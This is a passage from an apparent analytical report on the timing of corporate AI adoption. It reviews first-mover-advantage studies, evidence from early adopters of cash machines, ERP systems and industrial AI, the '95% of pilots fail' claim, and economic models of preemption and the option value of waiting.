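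Part of the pioneers' lead in survival came from the years they had the market to themselves. Robinson and Min measured each firm's survival from the year it entered. The typical follower arrived three years after the pioneer, so a pioneer's first ten years included about three without competitors. When Robinson and Min instead measured the pioneer's survival from the arrival of its first rival, the gap in ten-year survival rates fell from 18 percentage points to 7, which was too small to rule out chance in a simple comparison. A fuller analysis that allowed for differences such as firm size and industry growth still found a significant advantage for pioneers.

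A rough calculation gives a similar answer. If 48% of followers survive ten years, about 93% survive each year. A pioneer that faced the same yearly risk, but no risk in its first three years, would have a 60% chance of surviving ten years (0.93 to the seventh power). Three safe years would explain about 12 of the 18 percentage points.

The first company in a market benefits from a period without competitors, but that period has been getting shorter. Lieberman and Montgomery cite a study of 46 major innovations in which the average wait for a competitor fell from nearly 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years between 1967 and 1986. An advantage that depends on having no rivals will be smaller where rivals arrive within months.

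Robinson and Min's sample also left out short-lived markets. To save time, they compared editions of the register ten or even twenty years apart, so they missed products that appeared and vanished in between. Every market in their sample lasted at least ten years and attracted at least one follower, which excluded pioneers whose products nobody wanted or copied.

Such cases could change the result. About 110 of the 167 pioneers survived ten years. If the search missed another 62 pioneers that failed before anyone followed them, the pioneers' survival rate would fall to 48%, the same as the followers'. That is roughly one missing market for every three in the sample. Nobody knows the real number, but 62 is not absurd, given that Golder and Tellis cite a failure rate of about a third for new products in general. This correction matters more to a firm deciding whether to create a market than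 to one deciding whether to enter a market that will clearly exist.

The followers' results don't support waiting for long either. They were most likely to survive if they entered about two years after the pioneer, and their chances fell the longer they waited after that.

### What the meta-analysis did to the survivorship charge

By the late 1990s, enough studies existed to test whether the choice of method was producing the results. VanderWerf and Mahon (1997), in *Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Research Methods on Findings of First-Mover Advantage*, examined 66 statistical tests, 54 of which had found an advantage for early entrants. They compared the methods used in those 54 tests with the methods used in the other 12.

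The choice of measure mattered most. Tests that used market share were much more likely to find an advantage for pioneers than tests that used profit or survival. Tests were also more likely to find one if the researchers chose particular industries to study or didn't measure how strong the competing firms were. Tests that avoided all the questionable practices found an advantage no more often than expected by chance. But VanderWerf and Mahon found little evidence that excluding firms that had not survived affected the results.

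Survivorship bias is unlikely to have created the whole belief in first-mover advantage, because the databases probably left out failed followers as well as failed pioneers. Excluding failures exaggerates how well each group did, but it favours pioneers over followers only if pioneers fail more often. Robinson and Min found that pioneers failed less often. Applying their ten-year survival rates to the PIMS figures for industrial goods, and counting failed firms as zero, reduces the pioneers' market share from 29% to 19% and the early followers' from 21% to 10%. The ratio of the pioneers' share to the early followers' therefore rises from about 1.4 to 1.9.

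The meta-analysis also measured how often tests found an advantage, not how large it was. Leaving out failed pioneers could double pioneers' apparent market share, as it did in Golder and Tellis's data, without changing whether pioneers or followers had the larger share. A test that includes some failed firms may still miss markets that died, or misclassify a follower as the pioneer.

Survivorship bias is therefore a strong objection to the claim that pioneers can expect 30% of a market, but a weaker one to the claim that they do better than followers. The bigger weakness of the second claim is that it measures success by market share. A pioneer starts with the whole market by definition and may lose it slowly. A firm can also spend so much to keep a large share that it earns little from it.

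Another problem is that skilled firms may be better able to enter first, and might have done well whenever they entered. Golder and Tellis point out that in one of the original PIMS studies, the effect of pioneering on market share became slightly negative, though not significantly so, once the researchers controlled for product quality, price and advertising. That adjustment may go too far, because if entering first helped a firm build a better product, controlling for quality also removes part of the benefit of being first.

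### Profits

Fewer studies have looked at profits, and their results are less consistent. Boulding and Christen (2003), in *Sustainable Pioneering Advantage?*, found that pioneers had higher profits for the first 12 to 14 years and lower profits after that. Customers continued to favour pioneers, but pioneers also had higher costs than later entrants, which more than cancelled the benefit. Pioneers could keep their lead if they had patents, a strong market position and customers who learned little about competing products.

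Pioneering can be a good investment even if it leaves a firm at a disadvantage in the long run. If it adds 1 to the firm's profit each year for 13 years and then subtracts 1 every year after that, at a discount rate of 10% the gains are worth 7.1 today and the losses 2.9. The gains are worth more than the losses at any discount rate above about 5.5%.

But Boulding and Christen used PIMS data, so their pioneers were surviving businesses that had classified themselves. Their finding of 12 years of higher profits therefore leaves out pioneers that went bankrupt early. Robinson and colleagues reported a different pattern in their 1994 survey. Pioneers' accounting profits were generally lower for the first four years and higher afterwards, as one would expect if creating a market is expensive. Because these results differ so much, the average effect on profit is still an open question.

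### The pace of change

Since about 2005, researchers have focused less on how the average pioneer fares and more on when pioneering helps a firm. Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla proposed that this depends on how fast the technology and the market change. The table follows Lieberman and Montgomery's summary of this framework and gives one example product for each combination of speeds.

| | Market changes slowly | Market changes fast |
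|---|---|---|
| **Technology changes slowly** | A lasting advantage is possible (Scotch tape) | A lasting advantage is likely for a pioneer that can serve the growing market (sewing machines) |
| **Technology changes fast** | An advantage is unlikely, even at first (digital cameras) | A brief advantage is possible, a lasting one unlikely (personal computers) |

When technology changes slowly, followers mostly have to imitate the pioneer, which can resist them with patents, loyal customers or good locations, but when it changes fast, followers can sell something better. The framework fits Kodak well, since the company's early start in digital cameras gave it little protection against cheaper cameras and then phones. But Suarez and Lanzolla did not define "slow" and "fast" precisely, and finding a product that illustrates each combination is easier than classifying a new market before its history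 is known.

European mobile phone companies provided a better test. Gomez, Lanzolla and Maicas (2016), in *The Role of Industry Dynamics in the Persistence of First Mover Advantages*, followed 65 operators in 19 countries from 1998 to 2008, a period that included the change from second-generation (2G) to third-generation (3G) networks. The data covered every operator, and entry dates were clear because companies entered in distinct waves.

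Before 3G arrived, a pioneer's profit margin was 4.44 percentage points higher than that of a follower with the same margin in the previous quarter. Afterwards the difference was 1.58 points. The pioneers' advantage in market share fell only from 1.39 points to 1.27, so a researcher who looked only at market share would have missed most of the change.

The simple averages also converged. In 1999 pioneers had a margin of 37% and followers 4%, but by 2008 the figures were 39% and 28%. New technology can't explain all of this convergence, because many followers were young companies in 1999 and would probably have become more profitable anyway. Pioneers were still ahead in 2008, although UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* reports that their advantages disappeared. No country had more than five operators, so followers had less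 room to overtake pioneers than in most markets.

### Lieberman's verdict

In the UCLA article, published in 2026 shortly before his retirement, Lieberman looks back on almost forty years of reviewing this research. "On balance, first-movers don't do well," he says. "They go away." He thinks the problem of counting failed pioneers is still unsolved, and doubts that some of the questions he raised in 1988 can ever be answered. He once started studying whether internet companies in the 1990s had gained by going first, but gave up because he could not decide which firms counted as first or how long an advantage had to last.

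His advice depends on the firm's size. He thinks industry giants should usually be fast followers, ready to enter once someone else has paid to create the market. He sees pioneering a market, or a niche within one, as the only good option for small start-ups, although it did not help most internet companies of the 1990s. He doesn't recommend entering late.

Lieberman's general conclusion is more negative than some of the evidence. Robinson and Min found that pioneers outlived early followers, and Lieberman and Montgomery described the evidence on survival as mixed in their chapter. But he may be allowing for pioneers that no study has found, which would lower the average. His narrower statement, that being first is better "in some circumstances", fits the research well. Many managers hold a much stronger belief, and *Believing in First Mover Advantage* (2007) used experiments to investigate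 why it persists.

### Why the evidence transfers only partly to firms that use AI

All these studies are about firms that sell new products, while most firms considering AI would only use it. An insurer that processes claims with AI is not competing for a share of the AI market. If it starts two years before its rivals, it may have lower costs for those two years, but it still competes with them in the insurance market. It has no close equivalent to the period without competitors that accounted for much of the pioneers' better survival in Robinson and Min's data.

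The mechanisms that protect a pioneer also work differently for a customer. If the insurer buys its system from an AI developer, the developer owns the technology and can sell it to every other insurer. Switching costs also protect the developer, because an early customer that has rebuilt its claims department around one system may find it expensive to move to a better one, while a later customer can choose freely. Network effects are unlikely, since a policyholder gains little when other people's claims go through the same software. The insurer might still gain something rivals can't buy, such as staff who know how to use the system well, but research on pioneers did not measure that.

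Some firms that use AI do enter new markets. A law firm that is the first to sell instant contract reviews at a fixed price is a market pioneer as well as an early adopter. The research applies more directly to that firm, and to companies that sell AI systems. Suarez and Lanzolla expect a pioneer's lead to be short when technology is changing quickly, as AI is.

For most firms deciding when to buy AI, these findings can't support either adopting early or waiting. The 47% failure rate and the better survival of pioneers in industrial markets both describe firms that bet on a product customers had never bought before. They don't show that nearly half of early AI adopters will fail, or that early adopters will outlive late ones. An insurer buying AI, for example, already has customers, and its main risk is that the system will cost more than it saves.

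## How early adopters of business software and AI have fared

The closest precedents for firms that would use AI rather than sell it are technologies that earlier firms bought for their own operations, such as cash machines and accounting software. Researchers have studied these technologies for decades and have recently begun to publish similar studies of AI. Adopters usually took a long time to benefit, often after a period of losses. However, the studies mostly covered firms and projects that had survived long enough to benefit.

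### Cash machines

The best historical evidence for adopting early comes from banking. Dos Santos and Peffers (1995), in *Rewards to Investors in Innovative Information Technology Applications*, followed 2,534 American banks from 1971 to 1983. Banks that installed cash machines between 1971 and 1973 made long-lasting gains in market share. Early adoption also raised banks' income. Banks that installed the machines only a few years later, between 1974 and 1979, gained no market share, much as the laggard argument would predict.

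At banks, these gains appeared more than four years after adoption, and only the earliest adopters became more efficient, according to the dissertation *Information technology impact on performance*. Dos Santos and Peffers (1991), in *The Effects of Early Adoption of Information Technology*, linked early adopters' gains in market share to operating in states with certain banking regulations.

A cash machine is an unusual purchase because customers use it themselves. A bank that had one in 1972 could provide cash on Sundays when nearby banks could not, which made the bank a little like a market pioneer. An insurer's customers, by contrast, may never notice which software handles their claims.

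*The Returns to Early Adoption of Information Technologies* examines whether early adopters of cash machines kept their advantage once every rival had them. It covers 76 Spanish savings banks from 1988, when all of them had at least one cash machine, to 2004. The early adopters were the 11 banks that already had machines in 1981, when Spanish savings banks had one for every 52 branches. The main measure of profit was return on assets (pre-tax profit as a percentage of everything the bank owns), which averaged 1.09%.

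Each extra machine per branch was associated with a return 0.43 percentage points higher at the early adopters and 0.19 points higher at the other banks. Given how many machines each group had, the early adopters' advantage was about 0.27 points, a quarter of the average bank's return. By 2000–2004 the late adopters had nearly as many machines per branch (1.26, compared with 1.33 at the early adopters), but the estimated advantage had grown to 0.33 points. If the advantage had come from learning to use the machines sooner, it should have shrunk as the other banks learned. It is more likely that the early adopters attracted customers early and kept them.

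However, 11 banks is a small group. All the banks kept adding machines throughout the period, so anything else that made those 11 increasingly profitable would look like a return on their machines. The result held up in several statistical checks for whether better banks had chosen to adopt first. The size of the early group also depended heavily on the cut-off year. Moving it from 1981 to 1982 would have raised the share of early adopters from 14% to 54%.

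Banks that merged stayed in the data until the merger, after which the merged bank counted as a new firm. But the data start seven years after the early adopters bought their machines, so any bank that disappeared in those years is missing.

The choice of which technology to study also affects the results. Dos Santos and Peffers set out to study the first movers in *successful* applications, and we now know that cash machines succeeded. A study of early adopters of home banking in the 1980s would probably be much less encouraging. Chemical Bank in New York launched Pronto, a service for banking from a home computer, in 1983 and closed it six years later. AI as a whole is likely to spread as cash machines did, but the AI product a firm buys this year could still fail as Pronto did.

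### Company-wide software

Most firms that installed SAP's R/3 software did not collapse, although the best-known story about it is FoxMeyer's bankruptcy. *Investment in Enterprise Resource Planning* (Hitt, Wu and Zhou, 2002) used SAP's American sales records for 1986 to 1998 and matched about 350 buyers to their published accounts. The buyers were between 2.3% and 4.2% more productive than other listed firms, after allowing for industry and year. A typical installation cost about $15 million and took 21 months, and firms began to benefit after an average of 31 months.

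Hitt and colleagues compared firms that had bought SAP software with firms that had not. They did not compare early buyers with late ones. Most measures of performance improved during installation, but part of the gain disappeared just after it ended, and the researchers had too little later data to tell whether performance recovered. A buyer that went bankrupt, as FoxMeyer did, could contribute figures only for the years before its collapse.

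They also thought that stronger firms tended to buy the software, which would explain part of the difference. Aral, Brynjolfsson and Wu (2006), in *Which Came First, IT or Productivity?*, tested this with data on 623 large American companies that were customers of one software vendor between 1998 and 2005. The data gave separate dates for buying a system and starting to use it, which can be years apart. The equipment maker Scientific-Atlanta, for example, bought R/3 in December 1994 and had it fully working in January 1997. If strong firms bought more software, their performance should already have been high when they bought it. Aral and colleagues found that higher performance was linked to using a company-wide system, but they found no link to buying one.

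This is good evidence that the software itself helped. But a firm that buys a system and abandons it before it works has no starting date, so the positive result applies only to completed projects. A manager deciding whether to buy also needs to know how many buyers never finished.

By contrast, firms that later bought systems for managing suppliers and customers were already performing well when they bought them. Aral and colleagues concluded that firms which had gained from their first system went on to buy more. Comparing buyers of the newest technology with other firms therefore partly means comparing firms that had succeeded with the previous technology with firms that had not.

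### Fashionable technology

The studies of cash machines and R/3 covered products that became standard. *The Surprising Impact of Fashions in Information Technology* (Wang, 2010) instead covered eight technologies, including e-commerce, data warehouses and knowledge management, chosen because the press had been enthusiastic about them. Among 109 companies from the Fortune 500 lists of 1994 to 2003, those that invested more than their peers in fashionable technology performed worse the following year, but better by the third year.

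Their chief executives benefited sooner, typically earning about $45,000 more the next year for every $1 million the company invested, regardless of how the company performed. The companies that invested also gained in reputation. So did companies that had not invested but were named in articles about the technology, although these mentions did not improve their performance. A chief executive who follows a fashion can therefore be rewarded in the same year that the company bears the cost.

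The third-year gain supports adoption, at least for large companies. Wang notes that most of the eight technologies became part of ordinary work, whereas many companies had abandoned fashionable management methods such as quality circles. But the sample included only companies that appeared in Fortune's rankings of admired companies and answered an annual survey about their technology budgets, and few companies close to bankruptcy would have done both.

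### AI in American factories

The most detailed study of early AI users found a similar dip. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the US Census Bureau to survey manufacturers about their use of AI in 2017 and 2021. The survey came before ChatGPT, so the AI was mostly machine vision, forecasting, and software for maintenance and quality control. About 23% of plants used AI in 2021.

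McElheran and colleagues combined each plant's answers into an index of how much AI it used. They then estimated how productivity changed when the index rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much plants typically vary. Productivity means output relative to all the labour, equipment and materials used to produce it.

| Comparison | Estimated change in productivity |
|---|---|
| Similar plants in 2021 | −1.33% |
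| The same firms in 2012 and 2017 | About −2% |
| Plants that adopted only because they had AI expertise | About −44% |

The last estimate needs caution. McElheran and colleagues compared plants whose managers named a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle with plants whose managers did not. They assumed that this expertise affects how well a plant runs only by changing how much AI it uses. Having the expertise raised AI use by only about 8%, so the method turns a small difference between plants into a large estimated effect and magnifies any error in the assumption. The result also applies to only about 3% of plants, which had less digital information than average. It suggests that poorly prepared adopters can lose a great deal, but an ordinary manufacturer should not expect a 44% loss.

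The smaller losses are more believable because two different methods produced them. They also have a plausible cause. Plants that adopted AI held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff, all signs that managers were reorganising production. The losses were worst at plants at least 25 years old. Many of these dropped routines that had worked well, such as asking frontline workers to review performance figures, and this could explain about half of their loss. ("AI isn't plug-and-play," McElheran says in MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms*.)

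Firms already using AI in 2017 had faster growth in sales, jobs and output per worker by 2021 than other firms. Greater AI use was associated with 0.8% growth in employment, while employment in manufacturing as a whole fell by 1.5%. Among younger plants, output per worker grew about 2% more for each standard deviation increase in AI use.

McElheran and colleagues state that these gains are "conditional on survival", so the comparison excludes a firm that adopted AI in 2016 and closed in 2019. Closures could matter because the gains are small. If AI users employ 0.8% more people than they otherwise would, one additional closure for every hundred users of average size would cancel the gain. The estimates of early losses also exclude closed plants, so the average loss among everyone who tried AI could be larger than estimated.

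Newer models may have made the dip smaller, because a general-purpose model can now do useful work without the years of factory data that a 2017 machine-vision system might have needed. But many of the losses came from disrupting established ways of working, and a 30-year-old plant still has to reorganise even if the model is better.

### Whether stronger firms adopt first

A technology can look useful just because well-run firms are more likely to adopt it early. Suppose, for example, that well-run firms earn 12 and other firms earn 8, whatever technology they use. If 60% of early adopters are well run but only 30% of late adopters are, early adopters will average 10.4 and late adopters 9.2, a 13% difference even though the technology has no effect on earnings.

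In the factory data, plants that used more AI appeared to do better before any adjustment. The advantage shrank and was no longer statistically significant once McElheran and colleagues adjusted for size and industry, and it became a disadvantage once they also adjusted for management and equipment.

McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, found that larger plants and those with well-organised production were more likely to use AI, but that a plant's earlier productivity did not predict whether it used AI. Large organisations are also ahead in using AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, a report on a McKinsey survey, found that 40% of respondents at organisations with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, compared with 22% at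 smaller ones.

A comparison of early and late AI adopters that ignores differences between the firms will favour the early ones simply because they are bigger. The distortion can be large. Companies that bought SAP's R/3 business software had market values about 13% higher than other listed firms of similar size, but the gap fell to 2.7% when Hitt and colleagues narrowed the sample to very large companies and adjusted for their spending on computers.

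### What executives report

*Firm Data on AI*, by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, covers newer AI than the factory data. It reports on a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, but nine in ten executives said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years and to cut employment by 0.7%. Forecasts like these have recently been too high. In 2025, 32% of respondents to McKinsey's survey expected AI to reduce their organisation's head count within a year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had (*AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, 2026).

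The productivity gains that workers report have also been slow to show up in company profits. Of the 1,719 people who answered McKinsey's 2026 survey, 80% said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it was having a meaningful effect on their organisation's operating profit. Fortune (2026) reports that the 37% figure had not changed in a year, although 44% said their organisations were expanding AI across the whole business.

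Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match. Writing code is only one step in making a product that people want, so if AI speeds up that step alone, work can pile up at the next one, such as reviewing or testing the code.

None of these surveys shows that early adopters did worse than late ones, because the headline figures combine firms that started in 2022 with firms that started last month. The figures also depend on what respondents believe. An executive may not notice a 1% rise in productivity, and someone who championed an AI project may see a gain that isn't there. A firm that has closed cannot answer a survey, so the surveys would miss any adopters that ruined themselves. Many of the answers also cover years when the models were much weaker, and a firm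 that saw no benefit from a 2024 chatbot might get a different result from the agents it could buy now.

### The claim that 95% of AI pilots fail

People who want to slow adoption often cite the claim, reported by newspapers around the world in August 2025, that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. A pilot is a small trial that a company runs before deciding whether to use a system more widely. The figure came from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by Aditya Challapally and colleagues at Project NANDA, a group that began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior managers at conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects.

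The report gives the share of organisations that reached each stage with two kinds of tool.

| Tool | Investigated | Ran a pilot | Implemented successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| **General chatbots**, such as ChatGPT | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| **Tools for specific tasks** | 60% | 20% | 5% |

The widely quoted 95% includes every organisation outside the 5% in the bottom row, but most of them never piloted a specialised tool. Of the 20% of organisations that did, a quarter succeeded. By the report's own figures, about 75% of pilots of specialised tools therefore failed, compared with about 20% of pilots of general chatbots.

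The researchers also defined success strictly. Users or executives had to have noticed a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, and the researchers looked for a financial return six months after the pilot. Nearly all the early cash machines and R/3 installations would have failed that test, because banks waited more than four years for results and R/3 buyers waited an average of 31 months. The research ended in June 2025, so any pilot with six months of results had finished by the end of 2024, using the models of that time.

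The sample was also small. If the 5% came from the 52 organisations interviewed, it represents about three of them. Even if the sample had been random, three successes out of 52 would be consistent with a true rate from about 1% to 16%. The researchers also had a stake in the findings, because Project NANDA develops technology that lets AI agents work together, and the report recommended tools of that kind as the remedy.

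Even if the 95% failure rate were accurate, it would not show that managers should wait. It has no comparison group, so it can't show whether firms that start later will have fewer failed pilots. People who cite it blame early adoption for projects that had not yet produced a return, which is the reverse of the error in the Kodak and Blockbuster stories.

A failed pilot is also much less serious than a failed firm. Companies run pilots to find out what doesn't work, and a high failure rate is normal for experiments. Ron Kohavi, who ran online experiments at Microsoft, reported that only about a third of the ideas his teams tested improved what they were meant to improve. A company that spends $50,000 on a pilot and finds the tool useless avoids buying it for every department.

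### Growth and market leadership

The strongest evidence for investing early in AI comes from large companies. In 2024 Tania Babina and colleagues published a study that used employees' CVs to measure how many AI specialists American listed companies had hired between 2010 and 2018. For each standard deviation of additional AI hiring, sales grew by about 20% more over the eight years. Employment and market value rose too. The companies grew mainly by developing new products, and the researchers found no clear improvement in productivity.

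Strong companies might simply have hired more specialists. To check, Babina and colleagues looked at companies that had long recruited from universities that happened to produce many AI graduates. These companies could hire specialists more easily for reasons unrelated to their prospects, and they also grew faster. But the study compared each company's position in 2010 and 2018, so it left out companies that failed or disappeared in between. The growth was also concentrated among the largest firms. McElheran and colleagues cite this difference in size in explaining why their own sample, which has many more small firms, shows early losses.

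The economist James Bessen makes the best case that falling behind in software can do permanent damage. In *The New Goliaths* (2022), he argues that leading firms such as Walmart have pulled away from their rivals by building large software systems that they do not share. He and his colleagues measured how often the largest firms in an industry lost their position to competitors. This rate rose in the decades before 2000 but fell sharply afterwards, and leaders that invested heavily in their own software were more likely to keep their position.

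If AI works the same way, late adopters could find the leaders impossible to catch. But Bessen's results contradict another part of the case against waiting, Hoffman's warning that technology is overthrowing large companies ever faster. Hoffman bases this on departures from the Fortune 500 since 2000, but Bessen found that leading firms had become less likely to be displaced over roughly the same period. The leaders he studied had already succeeded, so his research cannot show how many other firms spent heavily on software and never reached the top.

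Babina and Bessen both studied firms that developed technology in-house, by hiring specialists or writing software that competitors could not buy. Their results apply less to a firm that subscribes to the same AI service as its rivals, even if it subscribes early.

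## When adopting early pays and when waiting pays

Managers can't learn from studies of past technologies when to buy a new one, because the best time depends on conditions that vary from case to case, such as how fast prices are falling and whether rivals can win customers permanently. Since about 1980, economists have modeled this decision without relying on the histories of famous companies, and several of their models provide good reasons to adopt early.

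### Learning that takes years

One good reason to start early is that learning to use a technology takes much longer than buying it. In testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, Rinehart (2026) gave the example of electric power in factories. Factories had arranged their machines around a central engine, which drove them through belts, and the biggest gains from electricity came only after owners redesigned production around it. Rinehart expects generative AI to follow the same pattern, with productivity depending on "the slow process of learning how to use the technology well". If reorganising takes five years, a firm that waits until the benefits are obvious will wait another five years to receive them.

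But late adopters can sometimes copy what early ones learned. Once a few factories had worked out a good layout, others could hire their engineers. Learning is a reason to adopt early only if a firm has to learn for itself. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, argues that firms often have to do so with AI. A firm has to find out which of its tasks suit AI, prepare its own data and decide who handles the exceptions, and it can't acquire that knowledge "simply by waiting for a better model".

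An early adopter's lead can also grow over time. *Learning and the Timing of New Technology Adoption* (2020) models two firms that could launch an uncertain new product. The more the first firm sells, the faster it learns, so it has a reason to price low at first, and its lead may grow. So far, there is only weak evidence for the view that early AI firms gain a similar advantage by collecting data that later ones can't match. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026), a literature review from a think tank that favours light regulation, found limited support for "data moats" that keep rivals out.

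A firm also has to survive the learning period. In a model by Pérez and Ponce (2013), adoption disrupts a firm's work and puts it at a disadvantage. The firm needs customers to learn from, but its rival can take them, so the firm may reject a technology that would have left everyone better off. *Entry Timing Strategies* (Fosfuri, Lanzolla and Suarez, 2013) cites a study of hard-disk makers in which entering early helped only firms with strong technology. Pioneers with weak technology survived less often than other firms, including late entrants.

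### Rivals who may take the market

A firm might also adopt early because its rivals will. Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026), a post on an economics blog, accepts that established institutions adopt slowly. But it suggests that if firms that use AI well become far more productive, new firms could displace old ones, and "there's potential for tiny firms to quickly eat large lunches". Surveys might miss the change, because a small share of workers could produce a large share of sales. The author presents this as a possibility and gives no evidence that it has happened.

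Economists call it preemption when a firm adopts early to get ahead of a rival. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe 2002) surveys the main models. In Jennifer Reinganum's 1981 model, two firms choose when to adopt a technology whose price falls over time. The first firm to adopt gains more than the second, and also takes business from it.

Suppose two rival firms each earn 10 a year. A new machine costs 100 today, and its price falls by about 14% a year. If only one firm has the machine, it earns 20 a year and the other earns 8. If both have it, each earns 11. The interest rate is 10%.

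Reinganum assumed that firms commit to their adoption dates at the start. In this example, one firm would buy after about six years and the other after about 14. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, dropped this assumption. Each firm can see that buying first is worth more, so it plans to buy slightly before its rival, which responds by planning to buy earlier still. This continues until buying first is worth no more than buying second, which moves the first purchase up to about six months, when the machine still costs 92.

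| | Profits of first adopter, in today's money | Profits of second adopter |
|---|---|---|
| **Firms commit to dates** | 111 | 94 |
| **Firms race** | 85 | 85 |
| **Neither firm ever adopts** | 100 | 100 |

The race leaves both firms worse off than if nobody had invented the machine. It also removes the penalty for being second, so the firm that buys 14 years later does exactly as well as the first. The laggard argument is right that rivals can force a firm to buy early, but wrong that buying early must put the firm ahead.

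Fudenberg and Tirole found that the equal payoffs do not carry over to markets with more than two firms, and that if the gain from going first is small enough, both firms may adopt together at a late date. In *Preemptive Adoptions of an Emerging Technology*, Riordan and Salant (1994) modeled firms that can upgrade repeatedly. When two firms compete on price, the same firm makes every upgrade, but the race to upgrade reduces the value of its profits to zero.

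The theory favors speed more when firms race for a single prize. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that a tiny head start can make rivals give up, unless a firm that is behind can leap ahead. This result applies more to companies developing AI than to an insurer buying it.

Researchers have found some evidence of preemption. Hoppe cites David Genesove's study of American daily newspapers in the 1960s. In towns that had once had two papers, if one had closed, the survivor was less likely to adopt offset printing presses, presumably because it no longer had a rival to beat. But a study of computer-controlled machine tools in Britain found little sign that firms were racing to adopt before their rivals, and found that firms' size and expectations mattered more.

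### What a firm gains by waiting

The simplest reason to wait is a falling price. If a system costs 100 now and 80 next year, and the interest rate is 10%, paying 80 next year is equivalent to paying about 73 today. Waiting saves a firm about 27, so it should wait unless the system would earn more than that in its first year.

Waiting can also pay because a better version may be coming. Hoppe describes a model by Yves Balcer and Steven Lippman in which news of a discovery leads firms to put off buying the technology already on sale. This might explain why American steelmakers were slow to adopt the basic oxygen furnace, a major advance in steelmaking. Its developers had it working in 1949, but no major American producer adopted it until 1964. It accounted for only 12% of the country's capacity by 1968, but 80% by 1980. Ulrich Doraszelski has argued that firms may have been waiting until the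 furnace was good enough, rather than delaying out of complacency.

A firm that waits can also learn from other firms' mistakes. In Hoppe's own model, the first adopter shows everyone whether the technology works. If it will probably work, the firms race to adopt it. If success is doubtful, each would rather let the other go first, and a small drop in the chance of success can turn a race into a waiting game and raise both firms' profits. But somebody has to go first, and in a related model by Marco Mariotti, every firm may wait for ever.

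Waiting has value because a firm can decide after it knows more. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, with no running costs. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal probability. At 10% interest, the expected income is worth $1,100 today, so building now has an expected gain of $300. If the firm instead waits a year and builds only if the price rises, the expected gain is worth $386 today.

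The $86 difference is the option value of waiting, which is what a firm gains by postponing a costly, hard-to-reverse decision until it knows more. The usual business-school rule, to invest whenever the value exceeds the cost, leaves this out. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1986) found that, under reasonable assumptions, the option value is large enough that a firm should wait until the benefits are twice the cost.

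Dixit and Pindyck (1995), in *The New Option View of Investment*, introduced this reasoning to a wider audience. The name comes from financial options, which give their holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share later. An investment opportunity is similar only if the firm can't get its money back after investing and can still invest later if it waits. Pindyck concedes that rivals sometimes "make it imperative for a firm to invest quickly". Waiting also means losing the first year's income. If the widget factory cost less than $642, that loss would outweigh the value of knowing more, so the firm should build at once.

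### How costly delay has to be

A single calculation can include the reasons both to hurry and to wait. Suppose adopting an AI system costs 100 and will bring in either 180 or 40, with equal probability. Adopting now is worth 10 on average (0.5 × 180 + 0.5 × 40 − 100).

If the firm waits a year, it will learn which outcome to expect and adopt only in the good case. If delay costs nothing else, that is worth 0.5 × 80 ÷ 1.1, or about 36, at a 10% discount rate. But delay may cost the firm customers or experience. If it lowers the good outcome by L, waiting is worth

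0.5 × (80 − L) ÷ 1.1

This is more than 10 as long as L is below 58, so the firm should wait unless a year's delay would make it lose about a third of the 180 it could have earned.

In these terms, the laggard argument is a claim that L is large. A manager can estimate L without reference to Kodak. Suppose the 180 is the value of ten equal yearly savings, and the system will be obsolete in ten years whenever the firm installs it. Starting a year late loses one of the ten savings, which lowers the good outcome to about 169, so L is 11. Hurrying would make sense only if rivals also permanently took business worth another 47. If the system will be obsolete in three years, a year's delay costs 54, and losing a few customers would justify adopting now.

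If adopting now also carries an expected harm of 8 from accidents, which a year of testing would remove, it is worth 2 and the threshold for L rises to 75.6. The table shows how this and other changes to the original example affect the result.

| Change to the example | Value of adopting now | Wait unless L exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 10 | 58 |
| **Accident cost of 8, which testing removes** | 2 | 75.6 |
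| **Price falls from 100 to 80 in a year** | 10 | 78 |
| **What the firm learns is right only 80% of the time** | 10 | 37.5 |
| **Firm can cancel, halving the loss in the bad case** | 25 | 25 |
| **Chance of the good outcome is 70%** | 38 | 20 |

The original example favors waiting because it assumes that a year is enough to remove all doubt. That assumption is optimistic for AI, since an insurer might watch a rival's claims system for a year and still not know whether a similar system would suit its own policies.

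How easily a firm can reverse its decision also makes a large difference. *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment* shows that being able to withdraw from an investment makes investing now more attractive, while being able to expand later makes it less so. A firm that pays monthly for a chatbot can cancel, so it has little reason to wait. Rebuilding a claims department around one supplier's system is much harder to undo, especially if the experienced staff have left. A firm may reasonably adopt the chatbot this week and put off rebuilding the department for two years.

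Firms seem to wait when technology is uncertain. Hoppe reports that makers of circuit boards were less likely to adopt a new assembly method if they were unsure how fast it would improve. More skilled firms were also less likely to adopt early, perhaps because they could learn more by waiting. Tewari cites a 2026 study by Priyank Gandhi and colleagues, who found that firms whose workers were more exposed to generative AI cut their investment after the launch of a widely used AI assistant in late 2022. Gandhi and colleagues attribute this partly to the option to wait.

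### Harm that falls on outsiders

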